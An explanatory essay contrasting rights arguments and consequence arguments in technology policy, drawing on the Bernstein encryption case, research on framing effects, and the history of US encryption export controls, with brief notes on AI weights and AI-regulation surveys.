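# Rights arguments and consequence arguments in technology policy disputes: encryption, software licensing, dual-use research and AI

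## What separates a rights argument from a consequence argument?

People who oppose or defend a rule about technology usually argue in one of two ways. A *rights argument* is a claim that the rule is wrong, or required, because someone has a right, whatever the balance of costs and benefits. A *consequence argument* is a claim that the rule is good or bad because of its expected effects, such as those on risk, security, cost or innovation. Both kinds appear in disputes over encryption software, software licences and patents, the publication of dangerous biological research and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Someone who argues from consequences needs to estimate what the rule will do, while someone who argues from a right needs to explain who holds it, against whom, and how much harm, if any, would override it.

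### One rule, four arguments

In the 1990s the US government required a licence before anyone posted encryption software where foreigners could download it. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only a person with the right key can read it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, wanted to circulate Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised. He had described it in a paper with equations, a computer program, and plain English instructions. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to "export" any of the three, though it later dropped the claim about the paper. Bernstein sued, and *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sets out much of each side's argument.

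The government made a consequence argument for the licence. A State Department official declared that the spread of encryption would help foreign intelligence targets keep information from the United States, and that terrorists and drug smugglers could use it to hide their messages. Bernstein made a rights argument against the licence, that a scientist may publish scientific ideas without first asking an official. If scientists have that right, they have it even if the licensing office occasionally catches a smuggler.

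Each side could also have used the other's kind of argument. An opponent of the licence can argue that it slows research and costs American firms sales, because foreign customers will buy from someone else. The strength of this argument depends on *foreign availability*, the degree to which people can get the restricted item from places the rule does not reach. The export regulations made an exception for other kinds of software that foreign sources already supplied, but not for encryption. A defender of the licence can claim a right to be safe. According to the entry on rights in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Henry Shue counts security as a "basic right", because nobody can fully enjoy any other right without it. If citizens hold such a right against their government, perhaps the government must control the tools that attackers use. The court's account of the government's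 case contains no such claim.

The kind of argument a speaker makes does not show which side they are on, and their vocabulary does not reliably show which kind of argument they are making. For example, two people may both cite "privacy" in support of strong encryption, one because it will mean fewer stolen credit card numbers and the other because officials have no business reading private letters. A rough test is to ask whether the speaker would change sides if the facts about effects came out the other way. The first person should change sides if encryption turned out to help thieves more than it hindered them, but the second need not.

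Some arguments that appeal to rights fail this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes a "utilitarianism of rights", a view on which violations of rights are bad outcomes and the right action is the one that results in the fewest of them. An official who wants to censor one cryptographer to spare ten citizens a violent crime may reason this way. This is a consequence argument because it judges actions by how many rights violations result.

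### How much harm does it take to override a right?

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, compared rights to trump cards, writing that "individual rights are political trumps held by individuals" (quoted in Reason magazine's review of his book *Taking Rights Seriously*). On this account, a person has a right when a collective goal is not enough reason to deny them what they wish to do. By this reasoning, a modest gain in intelligence gathering does not justify using the licence to silence Bernstein, even if the gain is real and the public would vote for it.

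Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treated rights as *side constraints*, which are limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good the goal. Essential Scholars (2022), a series of introductions to political thinkers, explains that Smith's rights limit what Jones may justifiably do, much as physics limits what Jones can do, except that Jones is able to violate Smith's rights. Nozick's view rules out the official's calculation about the ten citizens, because the official may not violate Bernstein's right even to prevent more violations by other people.

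Neither metaphor settles what happens when two rights collide. If Bernstein and a citizen who wants protection from terrorists both hold trumps, somebody has to decide which right prevails. Many philosophers also doubt that any right is absolute. This doubt leads to *threshold* views, on which a right holds until the harm of respecting it grows large enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with torture. If the threshold lies somewhere between two lives and a thousand, a person may not torture an innocent to save two lives but may do so to save a thousand. In one version the threshold is the same for every right, and in another it is lower for minor rights than for grave ones. A believer in thresholds could reject the licence requirement for Snuffle and still accept one for a program that would let any reader disable a country's hospitals.

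The threshold view faces two well-known objections. Any exact threshold seems arbitrary, since it is hard to say why it should be a thousand lives and not nine hundred. And if the threshold varies with the gravity of the wrong, the view begins to look like a consequence argument that gives one side extra weight. *Two Conceptions of Rights* (Brink 2023) partly answers the first objection by arguing that a right can give way to sufficiently great harm without there being an exact point at which it does so, just as there is no exact grain at which sand becomes a heap. The second is harder to answer, but it matters less in practice than it seems to, because a right that can be overridden still changes who has to prove what. The defender of the licence must show that the harm is large, not just that the balance slightly favours the licence. The phrase "whatever the balance of costs and benefits"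 in the definition of a rights argument therefore means that an ordinary surplus of benefits does not defeat the claim, though a catastrophe might.

Brink also distinguishes two senses of "a right". A contributory right is a weighty reason that goes into a debate and usually wins, but can lose. A resultant right is the entitlement left once people have weighed everything. It therefore cannot lose, and it cannot be a premise in the debate that produces it. Someone who says "the licence is wrong because I have a right to publish", and means the final verdict by "right", is arguing in a circle. Most slogans about free speech and technology need the contributory sense to support a conclusion.

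The phrase "moral rights" can also mislead. Brink uses it for rights that people hold before any law grants them, as distinct from legal rights, which exist only because of law. Copyright lawyers use it for an author's rights to receive credit and to object to distortions of a work. Disputes about what governments may restrict mostly concern moral rights in Brink's sense and the legal rights that protect them.

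### What a court does with a rights claim

To take his moral claim to court, Bernstein had to turn it into a legal one under the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech. His lawyers challenged the licence as a *prior restraint*, a government ban or licence requirement that applies before publication. American courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment after publication, because licensing officials can abuse their power out of public view and writers start to censor themselves.

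The panel ruled against the government on narrower grounds than a general right of scientists to publish what they like. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with "national security and foreign policy interests", which the judges considered almost no limit. The agency had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, but there was no deadline after referral. Rejected applicants could not go to court. A licence with tight criteria, a short deadline and judicial review might have fared better. The Ninth Circuit also noted an exception for publications that would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people, but the government did not claim to have met that very high threshold.

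In cases that don't involve prior restraint, courts ask how strong a justification a law needs, which lawyers call the *level of scrutiny*. The American Civil Liberties Union's guide *First Amendment 101* (2026) starts with three questions: whether the government is regulating speech, what kind of speech it is, and on what basis the government regulates it. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) describes the levels that the answers lead to.

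| Level of scrutiny | Where courts usually apply it | What the government needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Laws that restrict conduct, not expression | A legitimate aim and a reasonable way of pursuing it |
| Intermediate | Laws that restrict speech regardless of its content; limits on advertising | An important aim, and a law not substantially broader than the aim requires |
| Strict | Laws that single out speech for its subject or message | A compelling aim, and the least restrictive means of serving it |

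A lawyer who has established that a law burdens speech must still argue about danger, because national security can count as a compelling aim. Under intermediate and strict scrutiny, the government has to prove that the harm is real and not conjectural, and that the law will materially reduce it. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Supreme Court's remark that a well-fitted law should show that its proponent "carefully calculated the costs and benefits" of the burden on speech. A rights case under heightened scrutiny is therefore partly a consequence case in which the government bears the burden of proof. A legislature may act on a plausible guess when it debates an ordinary bill, but not when the bill singles out speech for its content.

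How much this shift protects people depends on whether judges accept the government's account of the danger. The Congressional Research Service says the government can rarely meet strict scrutiny in speech cases. Brink cites Adam Winkler's study of federal decisions, in which 30 per cent of the laws that faced strict scrutiny survived it; the study covered constitutional rights generally, which may explain part of the difference. The worst example is *Korematsu* (1944), in which the Supreme Court announced "rigid scrutiny" of the wartime internment of Japanese Americans, but accepted that there was a pressing public necessity and upheld the internment.

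### Source code, object code and weights

Before any of this applies, a court must decide whether the restricted thing is speech. For software, the answer depends on which form is restricted.

*Source code* is the text that a programmer writes in a language such as C. People trained in the language can read it, and cryptographers use it to state a method precisely, much as economists use graphs. Before a computer can run it, a program called a compiler must translate it into *object code*, the binary instructions that a processor carries out. The majority in *Bernstein* relied on the fact that programmers write source code for other people to read. Judge Nelson's dissent emphasized the code's function, because once compiled it encrypts messages, and most people who want it have no interest in reading it. The majority expressly left open the question of object code.

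*Weights* are the numbers inside an AI model, often billions of them, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Engineers write source code for the training process, but nobody writes the weights, and a person who reads them in order learns almost nothing. Weights are also not instructions in the way object code is. A separate program loads them and combines them with a user's input to compute an output. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. An argument that source code deserves protection because humans read it needs extra steps to cover weights, and whether courts will take those steps is a separate dispute.

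### Framing, venue and control point

Advocates also choose where and how to argue their case. *Framing* is choosing which considerations a dispute is said to be about. The State Department classified Snuffle as a munition, while Bernstein's lawyers described the same program as a scientific publication. Calling it a munition raises questions about how enemies might use it, and calling it a publication raises questions about censorship.

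The *venue* is the body that decides, such as a court, legislature, agency, funder or standards group. The venue can change during a dispute. In December 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and Bernstein had to amend his complaint to sue Commerce as well. A *control point* is a step at which a government or other body can enforce a rule, such as publication, export, funding, hardware or hosted access. The encryption rule's control point was odd because printed source code needed no export licence, while the same text on a floppy disk did. Judge Nelson took this as a sign that the government wanted to control the tool and not the ideas. A sceptic would add that someone abroad could evade the rule by buying the printed code and typing it in.

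Many advocates make a *mixed argument*, which appeals to both rights and consequences, such as "this rule censors speech and will not stop criminals anyway". Snuffle itself was an example. Bernstein had noticed that the regulations controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. He built an encryption system around a hash function partly to show that the distinction was absurd. He claimed a right to publish Snuffle, which was also a demonstration that the rule did not work.

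Mixed arguments are sensible advocacy, but they make it hard to say afterwards which half did the work.

### What counts as winning, and what caused it

Advocates can win in three ways. An agency or legislature may repeal or narrow the rule, a court may adopt the principle so that it binds later cases, or people may change what they actually publish, sell or fund. One kind of win can come without another. In Bernstein's case, the rule changed but the court's principle did not survive. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him in May 1999, but in September the full court's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) sent the case to rehearing, and the panel's opinion lost its force. In January 2000, before any rehearing, the Commerce Department exempted publicly available encryption source code from the licence requirement, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*.

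Practice can also change without any change in the rule. No regulation forbade vendors to criticise the licensing process, but in 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reported that vendors complained they had reason to keep quiet because they depended on the officials who ran it.

The most prominent argument in a dispute did not necessarily produce the result, partly because the venue limits which arguments can succeed. A judge cannot strike down a regulation merely because it is bad for exports, so a firm that fears for its sales has good reason to support someone else's free speech claim. The briefs supporting Bernstein or filed as friends of the court came from civil liberties groups, but also from the National Association of Manufacturers, a coalition of Silicon Valley software companies and RSA Data Security, which sold encryption products.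 Court records will therefore be full of arguments about rights whatever motivated the people behind them, just as a trade agency's records will be full of arguments about costs.

Timing is weak evidence too. The Commerce Department acted eight months after the panel ruled, which is equally consistent with the government expecting to lose the case, giving in to industry, or recognizing how much encryption was already on sale abroad. Better evidence would include what officials wrote at the time, whether the new rule went further than the lawsuit required, and whether similar controls were dropped in places where nobody could invoke the First Amendment.

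## Can the way an argument is framed change a policy outcome?

Framing can change a policy outcome, but it seldom seems to do so by itself. Experimenters can shift people's opinions by emphasizing different considerations. But political scientists who follow real disputes for several years find that the terms of debate rarely change and that policy usually changes for some other reason.

The belief that framing is powerful owes a good deal to William Riker, a political scientist who collected cases in which a politician won by changing what a dispute was about. Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007), in *Washington*, retell the case of Senator Warren Magnuson, who wanted to stop the Nixon administration from shipping nerve gas from Okinawa to the United States. He first argued that the gas was dangerous, which is a consequence argument, but he lacked the votes because most senators were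 glad that it was going to another state. He then argued that the president had ignored a resolution requiring him to consult the Senate. This was a claim about the Senate's right to be consulted, which did not depend on how safe the gas was. Riker compared the vote with votes on related questions and concluded that the new argument had won over enough senators to ban the shipment. But Riker chose his cases because the tactic worked, so they cannot show how often it works.

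### What experiments show about opinion

In a classic experiment that Berry and colleagues describe, researchers asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. They told one group that 68 of every 100 surgery patients and 77 of every 100 radiation patients were alive after a year. They told another group that 32 surgery patients and 23 radiation patients of every 100 had died. Although the odds were identical, many more people in the second group chose radiation. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated a similar experiment about a deadly disease in 36 samples and found a framing effect about half as large as in the original disease experiment.

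Policy arguments usually differ in content as well as wording. In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict* (1997), Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley came close to testing a rights argument against a consequence argument. They showed students one of two television news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. Students who saw the story about free speech were more willing to let the Klan rally than those who saw the one about public disorder.

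Those students heard only one side, but most people in a public dispute hear both. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave adults and students different mixtures of arguments about limits on urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. The quality of an argument mattered more than how often people heard it, and hearing competing arguments reduced framing effects without eliminating them. In a 2010 follow-up, which included arguments about terrorism and civil liberties under the Patriot Act, they separated the competing messages by days or weeks. Most people then gave more weight to the message they had heard last, so an advocate who wins public support early may lose it before the legislature votes. Druckman had also found in earlier work that a frame is more likely to succeed when it comes from a credible source.

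### Moral arguments and the willingness to compromise

An advocate can also recast an argument in the other side's moral terms. *From Gulf to Bridge* (Feinberg and Willer, 2015) reports six studies on issues that included same-sex marriage, health care and military spending. People trying to persuade their opponents mostly appealed to their own values, but appeals to the audience's values usually worked better. Conservatives, for example, responded better to the argument that gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans than to an argument about fairness. An opponent of the encryption licence using this technique would tell a hawkish senator that American troops and banks need strong encryption. The technique assumes that liberals and conservatives differ in their moral intuitions, but how large that difference looks depends partly on how researchers measure it.

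Moral arguments may also make a settlement harder to reach. In three studies reported in *No Compromise*, Ryan (2017) measured how far people saw their political attitudes as moral. People with more moralized attitudes were more likely to oppose compromises, punish politicians who compromised and give up material gains. This held for both economic and other issues. Ryan describes moralization as a shift from maximizing gains to following rules, which is close to the difference between a consequence argument and a rights argument.

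Ryan measured attitudes people already held, so the studies don't show that hearing a moral argument makes anyone refuse a deal. Morgan Marietta's *From My Cold, Dead Hands* (2008) came closer to testing this, with experiments on "sacred rhetoric", meaning appeals to non-negotiable convictions. Such rhetoric pushed people towards absolutist reasoning and away from weighing costs and benefits.

If these findings hold outside the laboratory, rights arguments should do better in courts than in legislatures. A judge can rule for one party without bargaining, but a legislator usually has to settle for part of a bill, and supporters who see the issue as a matter of right may punish the legislator for compromising.

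### Experiments on AI regulation

Researchers have started to run similar experiments on AI, but most compare one consequence with another. *Existential Risk Narratives about Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. The result is evidence against the claim that talk of extinction crowds out concern about problems such as bias. It does not show whether either kind of warning increases support for a law.

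*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gets closer to policy. In this conjoint experiment, respondents see two invented proposals whose features vary, choose one, and say how strongly they support each. Each proposal is meant to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". It comes from either government authorities or technology firms, and applies at either the national or the international level. This design can separate the appeal of a purpose from the appeal of whoever is pursuing it, which ordinary polls mix together. But safety and innovation are both consequences, so the results can't show whether an advocate would do better to talk about rights.

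Surveys suggest why the choice of framing might matter. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. Those who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development or banning some advanced systems, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analyses attitudes to EU rules by mapping which survey answers predict others. Among people who saw AI mainly as an opportunity, support for regulation depended on what they thought of the policy's content, while attitudes among those who saw it mainly as a risk were more closely tied to ideology and emotion.

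Neither survey can establish that persuading people to see AI as a risk will also get them to support regulation, because people who already want strict rules may describe AI as risky for that reason. The surveys did not present people with an argument and measure whether their views changed.

### How often do real disputes change their terms?

The largest study of framing outside the laboratory is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009). The researchers drew a random sample of organizations from federal lobbying reports, weighted towards the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last issue they had worked on. The answers gave 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from trade with China to the sale of bear organs. The researchers interviewed 315 lobbyists and officials about the arguments each side was using, then went back 18 to 24 months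 later to see what had changed.

On 94 of the 98 issues, people were still arguing in the same terms. A new argument had joined the old ones on three issues and had taken over the debate on one. That issue was a tax on telephone bills, which phone companies wanted Congress to abolish. The debate changed because the economy weakened and legislators decided that they could not give up $5 billion a year, which hurt the phone companies' case.

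Policy changed much more often than the arguments did. After four years the government had changed its policy on 40 of the 98 issues, including significant changes on 27. Berry and colleagues conclude that policy change and reframing appear to be unrelated.

Three advantages predicted success better than new arguments did: defending existing policy, having the administration's support and, to a lesser extent, having more money and staff than the opposition. Defenders had an advantage because most attempts to change policy failed. The estimates cover each advantage's effect on a side's chances over two years, holding other factors constant.

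| Circumstance | Chance that defenders keep the policy | Chance that challengers change it |
|---|---|---|
| Administration does not oppose them | 88% | 24% |
| Administration opposes them | 29% | 6% |
| Few resources relative to opponents | 76% | 17% |
| Many resources relative to opponents | 94% | 32% |

The effect of resources was weaker after four years and had disappeared for challengers. Wealthy lobbies tend to attract wealthy opponents, and large imbalances occurred on only 19 issues. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than five per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

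The interviews also show what people in Washington argue about. Of the 172 sides whose arguments the team classified, 72 per cent argued about whether a policy would work, and 54 per cent about costs to businesses and other private parties. The classification has no category for rights. The nearest are equal treatment, which 41 per cent of sides raised, and whether government should be solving the problem at all, which 15 per cent raised. When one side complained of unequal treatment, the other side answered in 43 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent for arguments about feasibility. Lobbyists can apparently ignore a claim about fairness and keep arguing about whether the policy works.

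Changing the terms of a debate is hard. Berry and colleagues point out that opponents watch for any attempt and reply to it. A lobbyist who told a congressional aide one thing last year also loses credibility by saying something different now. Organizations invest in their arguments too. Lockheed Martin had spent years gathering evidence that its C-130 transport plane was reliable and cost-effective, so it had little reason to start building a different case. Some advocates won't change because they believe what they say. Environmentalists may add a point about the financial risks of nuclear power, but they will not stop talking about safety.

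The study covers issues already under way, so it doesn't measure how much the first framing of a new issue matters. A dispute over a new technology may be more open, because no one has yet built a reputation for one argument. The sample probably also undercounts court disputes, because the lawyers who bring lawsuits usually work outside the lobbying offices where the team found its respondents. The study therefore provides the least evidence about courts, where rights arguments have the most legal force and are most likely to succeed.

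The study also covered only two Congresses, which Berry and colleagues acknowledge is too short a time to detect a slow change in the terms of debate, such as the change in the death penalty debate. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, noted that lobbyists' success rate rose between the second and fourth years, and suggested that the rate might have passed 50 per cent over a longer period. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues return to the same 98 issues to see whether the same sides are still winning.

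### Innocence and the death penalty

In 1994 American courts imposed 314 death sentences, and about 80 per cent of the public supported execution for murderers (Baumgartner, De Boef and Boydstun, 2006, *The Discovery of Innocence*). By 2005 annual death sentences had fallen by more than half. *The Decline of the Death Penalty* (Baumgartner, Linn and Boydstun) attributes much of the fall to a new argument. For decades, people had mostly argued about whether execution was constitutional or moral. From the mid-1990s, opponents increasingly argued that courts make mistakes and that the state would sooner or later execute an innocent person.

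To measure the change, the researchers coded 3,939 *New York Times* stories from 1960 to 2005 for 65 different arguments. The newspaper ran 30 stories on capital punishment in 1996, most of them about events leading towards executions. In 2000 it ran 235, and the great majority were highly critical. Fairness, the category that includes innocence, hardly appeared before the 1980s but appeared in 134 stories in 2000 alone. Stories about morality split almost evenly for and against the death penalty, while 81 per cent of the fairness stories that took a side were against it. The researchers then modelled the number of death sentences each year and found that the coverage had a strong effect even after they controlled for the crime rate and the number of people exonerated from death row.

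The innocence argument has features of both a rights argument and a consequence argument. Executing an innocent person is a grave violation of a right. But someone whose only objection is the risk of error should accept the death penalty again if courts stopped making errors, so it is a consequence argument by the test of whether a change in the facts would change the speaker's mind. This may be why it worked. Most Americans still thought execution was morally acceptable, and they could accept the innocence argument without giving up that view, which they would have had to do to accept that the state has no right to kill.

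The argument itself may not have had such a large effect. DNA testing proved that some death row prisoners were innocent, so the new argument came with new evidence. The researchers control for exonerations to account for this, but exonerations were partly a result of the campaign. Students set up innocence projects, which found more wrongful convictions and led to more coverage. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the argument from that of the evidence. Over the same period, more states also gave juries the option of life without parole, which could have reduced death sentences regardless of news coverage.

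The argument probably still mattered, because the fall was steep and ordinary jurors, who read the same news as everybody else, imposed the sentences.

### Three routes from an argument to an outcome

The death penalty shows the first route, in which an argument changes public opinion and opinion changes decisions. Opinion affects decisions more directly when members of the public make them. In most states that have the death penalty, a single juror who worries about convicting the wrong person can prevent a death sentence, so a modest change in opinion can have a large effect. Opinion affects an export regulation much less directly, since few voters have heard of it and the officials who write it are not elected.

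The second route is to take the dispute to a different venue. After the phone companies lost in Congress, they and their allies went to court, where judges had to decide what the tax law covered. The government's need for the money, the argument that had defeated the companies in Congress, was irrelevant to that question. The companies' interests had not changed, but in a series of decisions the courts struck down the tax on long-distance calls. Bernstein's First Amendment claim had a similar effect in the encryption dispute, because it made a court consider whether the government could justify a licence requirement that officials had until then defended mainly to one another.

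Arguments do not always cause a change of venue. One of the 98 issues was whether to allow cheap generic versions of patented AIDS drugs for use in Africa. AIDS activists and human rights groups supported this. A drug industry lobbyist combined a rights argument, that the proposal would confiscate companies' patents, with a consequence argument, that it would reduce their incentive to develop a vaccine. Congress dropped the measure from a trade bill, and President Clinton then put it into effect by executive order. The activists won there because the president already agreed with them.

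The third route is through a coalition. A well-chosen argument gives groups with different interests something they can all say in public, so they can work together without settling their other disagreements. Environmental groups and car manufacturers, who usually oppose each other, both supported rules to reduce sulfur in petrol. Berry and colleagues infer that the environmentalists had to avoid arguments that would bring up their other quarrels with the car industry. An argument can therefore help to change policy without persuading any opponents. This may have happened when free-software activists and small firms campaigned against the software patent directive that the European Parliament rejected in 2005.

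Coalitions also make arguments harder to change, because every member has to agree to the new one. The typical side in the 98-issue study had eight prominent advocates. Ryan's findings suggest that a coalition that relies on a rights claim may also lose the members who joined on principle when the others accept a compromise.

### Do interests choose the arguments?

A sceptic can accept all of this evidence and still think that arguments explain very little. On this view, people decide what they want because of money, party or institutional position, and then pick whichever argument sounds best. There is plenty of evidence that they do. When the Senate debated a constitutional amendment to ban gay marriage, one supporter talked about protecting children and one opponent talked about states' rights, which conservatives traditionally champion. Republicans started to say "death tax" instead of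 "estate tax" after a pollster found that the new phrase made voters angrier. After the attacks of September 2001, a trade group for makers of road signs asked for more federal money, arguing that better signs would prevent traffic jams after a terrorist attack.

The rarity of reframing does not settle whether lobbyists can choose their arguments freely. They might switch more often if they could, but their interests are stable, and a company that wants the same thing every year has little reason to change its argument.

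Experiments are better evidence against the sceptic because researchers assign the arguments at random, so participants' interests cannot explain the resulting differences in opinion. But they don't show that changes in opinion then change policy. Outside the laboratory, the most useful cases are those in which interests stayed the same and the outcome changed. Magnuson's is one, if Riker read the votes correctly. Another is the superconducting supercollider, a giant particle accelerator that the House of Representatives endorsed in 1991 and voted against a year later. Berry and colleagues cite the political scientist Bryan Jones, who argues that members' underlying preferences had not changed. Opponents could always have complained about the accelerator's cost, but more members listened once concern about the budget deficit had grown.

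## Did free-speech and privacy arguments end the US controls on encryption exports?

Free-speech and privacy arguments helped end most US controls on encryption exports, but commercial pressure explains more of what the government did and when. Officials loosened the rules in steps between 1996 and 2000. Banks and large companies benefited early, and people who gave their code away had to wait for the last step. Privacy arguments had more effect on the Clipper chip, a government plan to keep copies of users' encryption keys, than on export controls.

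### Why the government treated encryption as a weapon

For most of the twentieth century, hardly anyone except soldiers, diplomats and spies had strong encryption. That began to change in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, a method that lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, saw this as a threat. *Clipper Meets Apple vs. FBI* (Schulze, 2017) quotes the NSA director's warning in 1979 that "unrestrained public discussion of cryptologic matters" would seriously damage the agency's work. This worry led some cryptographers to accept voluntary review of their papers from 1981.

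Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, so the government relied on export licences. In the early 1990s the State Department generally refused to let companies export products with keys longer than 40 bits, with exceptions for banks and foreign subsidiaries of US firms. A key is a string of binary digits, and an attacker can try every possible string. Each extra bit doubles the number of strings, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to break as a 40-bit key. In January 1997 it took three and a half hours to break a 40-bit key, according to *Encryption Technology*, the Congressional Research Service's 2001 history of the dispute.

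The limit also affected Americans, because most companies did not want to pay to make a strong version of a product for the US and a weak one for export. The Clinton administration knew this and used export rules to influence which products Americans could buy.

Software could also leave the country without anyone shipping it. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston 2015), a history by advocates of strong encryption, recounts that the Justice Department investigated him for three years because foreigners had obtained copies, although people had uploaded the program only to American sites. Zimmermann defended PGP with the slogan "If privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy". The slogan is mainly a prediction about who would obey a ban, although it sounds like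 a rights argument.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House announced a chip that would encrypt telephone calls while letting the police listen in. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key in two halves, one with the Treasury and one with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal technical standards. Officials with legal authority could combine the halves to decrypt a suspect's calls. This is called *key escrow*, and officials later called similar schemes *key recovery*. Buying the chip was voluntary, but the government planned to order so many that other buyers would follow.

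Two of the 320 comments NIST received were favourable. A 1994 CNN/Time poll found that 80 per cent of Americans opposed the chip, and one petition against it gathered more than 50,000 signatures. Some opponents made the rights argument that the government had no business holding citizens' keys. Others argued from consequences, saying that a store of keys would attract thieves, that criminals would use some other product, and that phone makers would have to buy an expensive chip from a single supplier. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that a user could disable police access and still use the encryption.

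Manufacturers sold only 10,000 to 15,000 Clipper phones, most of them to the government. These low sales are the best evidence in the dispute that privacy arguments worked, because the public heard the arguments and largely agreed. But Clipper needed willing customers, so its opponents could defeat it by persuading people not to buy the phones, whereas the State Department could refuse an export licence without anyone's consent.

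### Partial concessions, 1996 to 1999

The administration then offered to let companies export stronger encryption if an approved third party held the keys. Companies objected that nobody abroad would buy a product the US government could unlock.

In May 1996 the National Research Council published a long study of encryption policy from a committee chaired by Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state. The committee concluded that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages, that key escrow was unproven, and that the government should progressively relax export controls but not eliminate them. It also warned that a domestic ban on encryption without escrow would raise free-speech problems, but its main conclusion was a consequence argument. The security agencies could not easily dismiss the committee's members as activists.

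The Commerce Department took over licensing at the end of 1996 under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Exporters still needed permission for most strong encryption products, but the limits began to rise.

| Date | What companies could export fairly freely |
|---|---|
| Early 1990s | Keys up to 40 bits |
| December 1996 | Keys up to 56 bits for companies with plans to add key recovery; any length for products that already had it |
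| September 1998 | Keys up to 56 bits with no key-recovery plan; any length for banks, health care, online merchants and US subsidiaries |
| January 2000 | Any length for buyers other than governments, usually after one technical review |

The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) dropped the requirement for key-recovery plans, which ended the attempt to use export controls to spread key escrow.

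Congress was meanwhile considering bills that would have gone further. Representative Bob Goodlatte first introduced the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act in 1996, and it eventually had 258 sponsors, a majority of the House. Five House committees approved conflicting versions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, those from the Armed Services and Intelligence committees were much more restrictive than the other three. Neither SAFE nor a similar Senate bill became law.

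### What the final rule left in place

On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that it would remove most of the controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put this into effect the following January. Companies could now sell encryption of any strength to individuals and businesses abroad, and retail products to foreign governments.

The rule kept some controls on encryption exports. Most products still had to pass a technical review before their first export, although a company could start selling to non-government buyers 30 days after submitting a complete application unless the Bureau objected. Companies had to report some sales afterwards. Sales of non-retail products to foreign governments needed a licence, and exporters still could not sell to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. Anyone could post publicly available source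 code without review but had to send the Bureau its internet address or a copy.

These remaining controls help show what the government cared about most. A reporter at the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999) asked why sales to governments would still need a licence. The commerce secretary, William Daley, gave a vague answer about foreign policy, and John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, added, "Because we insisted on it."

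### Did the Bernstein lawsuit force the change?

If the lawsuit was the main cause, we would expect the government to have acted soon after losing, freed the kind of software the judges had ruled on, and kept its other controls. The timing fits, because the White House announced the change four months after the Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein. CIOL, an Indian technology news site, reported that observers thought President Clinton and Vice President Gore were trying to move just ahead of events, including the court ruling, bills in Congress and industry lobbying, that would have doomed the controls anyway.

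The ruling does not explain the scope of the change. The panel had ruled only on source code, while the September announcement was mostly about finished commercial products, which customers buy as object code or hardware. No judge had ordered the government to lift controls on those products. The first concessions also came in 1996, before any appeals court had ruled.

The government also kept to its plan after its legal position improved. The Ninth Circuit decided to rehear the case two weeks after the announcement, but the Commerce Department still published a rule that freed commercial products, as promised, and source code too. Breaking a public promise might have been embarrassing, but an agency would not have acted this way if a court order had been its only reason to change.

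Governments without a First Amendment moved in the same direction. In 1997 the European Commission rejected the American key-recovery proposals because they would weaken privacy, threaten economic growth and probably not work. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to lift controls on mass-market encryption products with keys of up to 64 bits.

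Nobody mentioned the lawsuit at the September briefing, but officials still defending a case have good reason not to admit they might lose it. The lawsuit probably did affect the rule, most likely in its treatment of source code. The Bureau said it had exempted public source code from review partly to take account of open-source development. The exemption also removed the licence requirement that Bernstein was challenging, which made it less likely that a higher court would rule against the government.

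### Did industry's lost sales drive it?

The most valuable markets opened first, as we would expect if lost sales were the main cause. By 1998 a foreign bank could buy American encryption of any strength, but a private person abroad could not. In August 1999 a subcommittee that advised the president on encryption exports complained that recent changes had neglected individual users. If the government had been responding mainly to arguments about privacy or free speech, it would probably have started with individuals and researchers.

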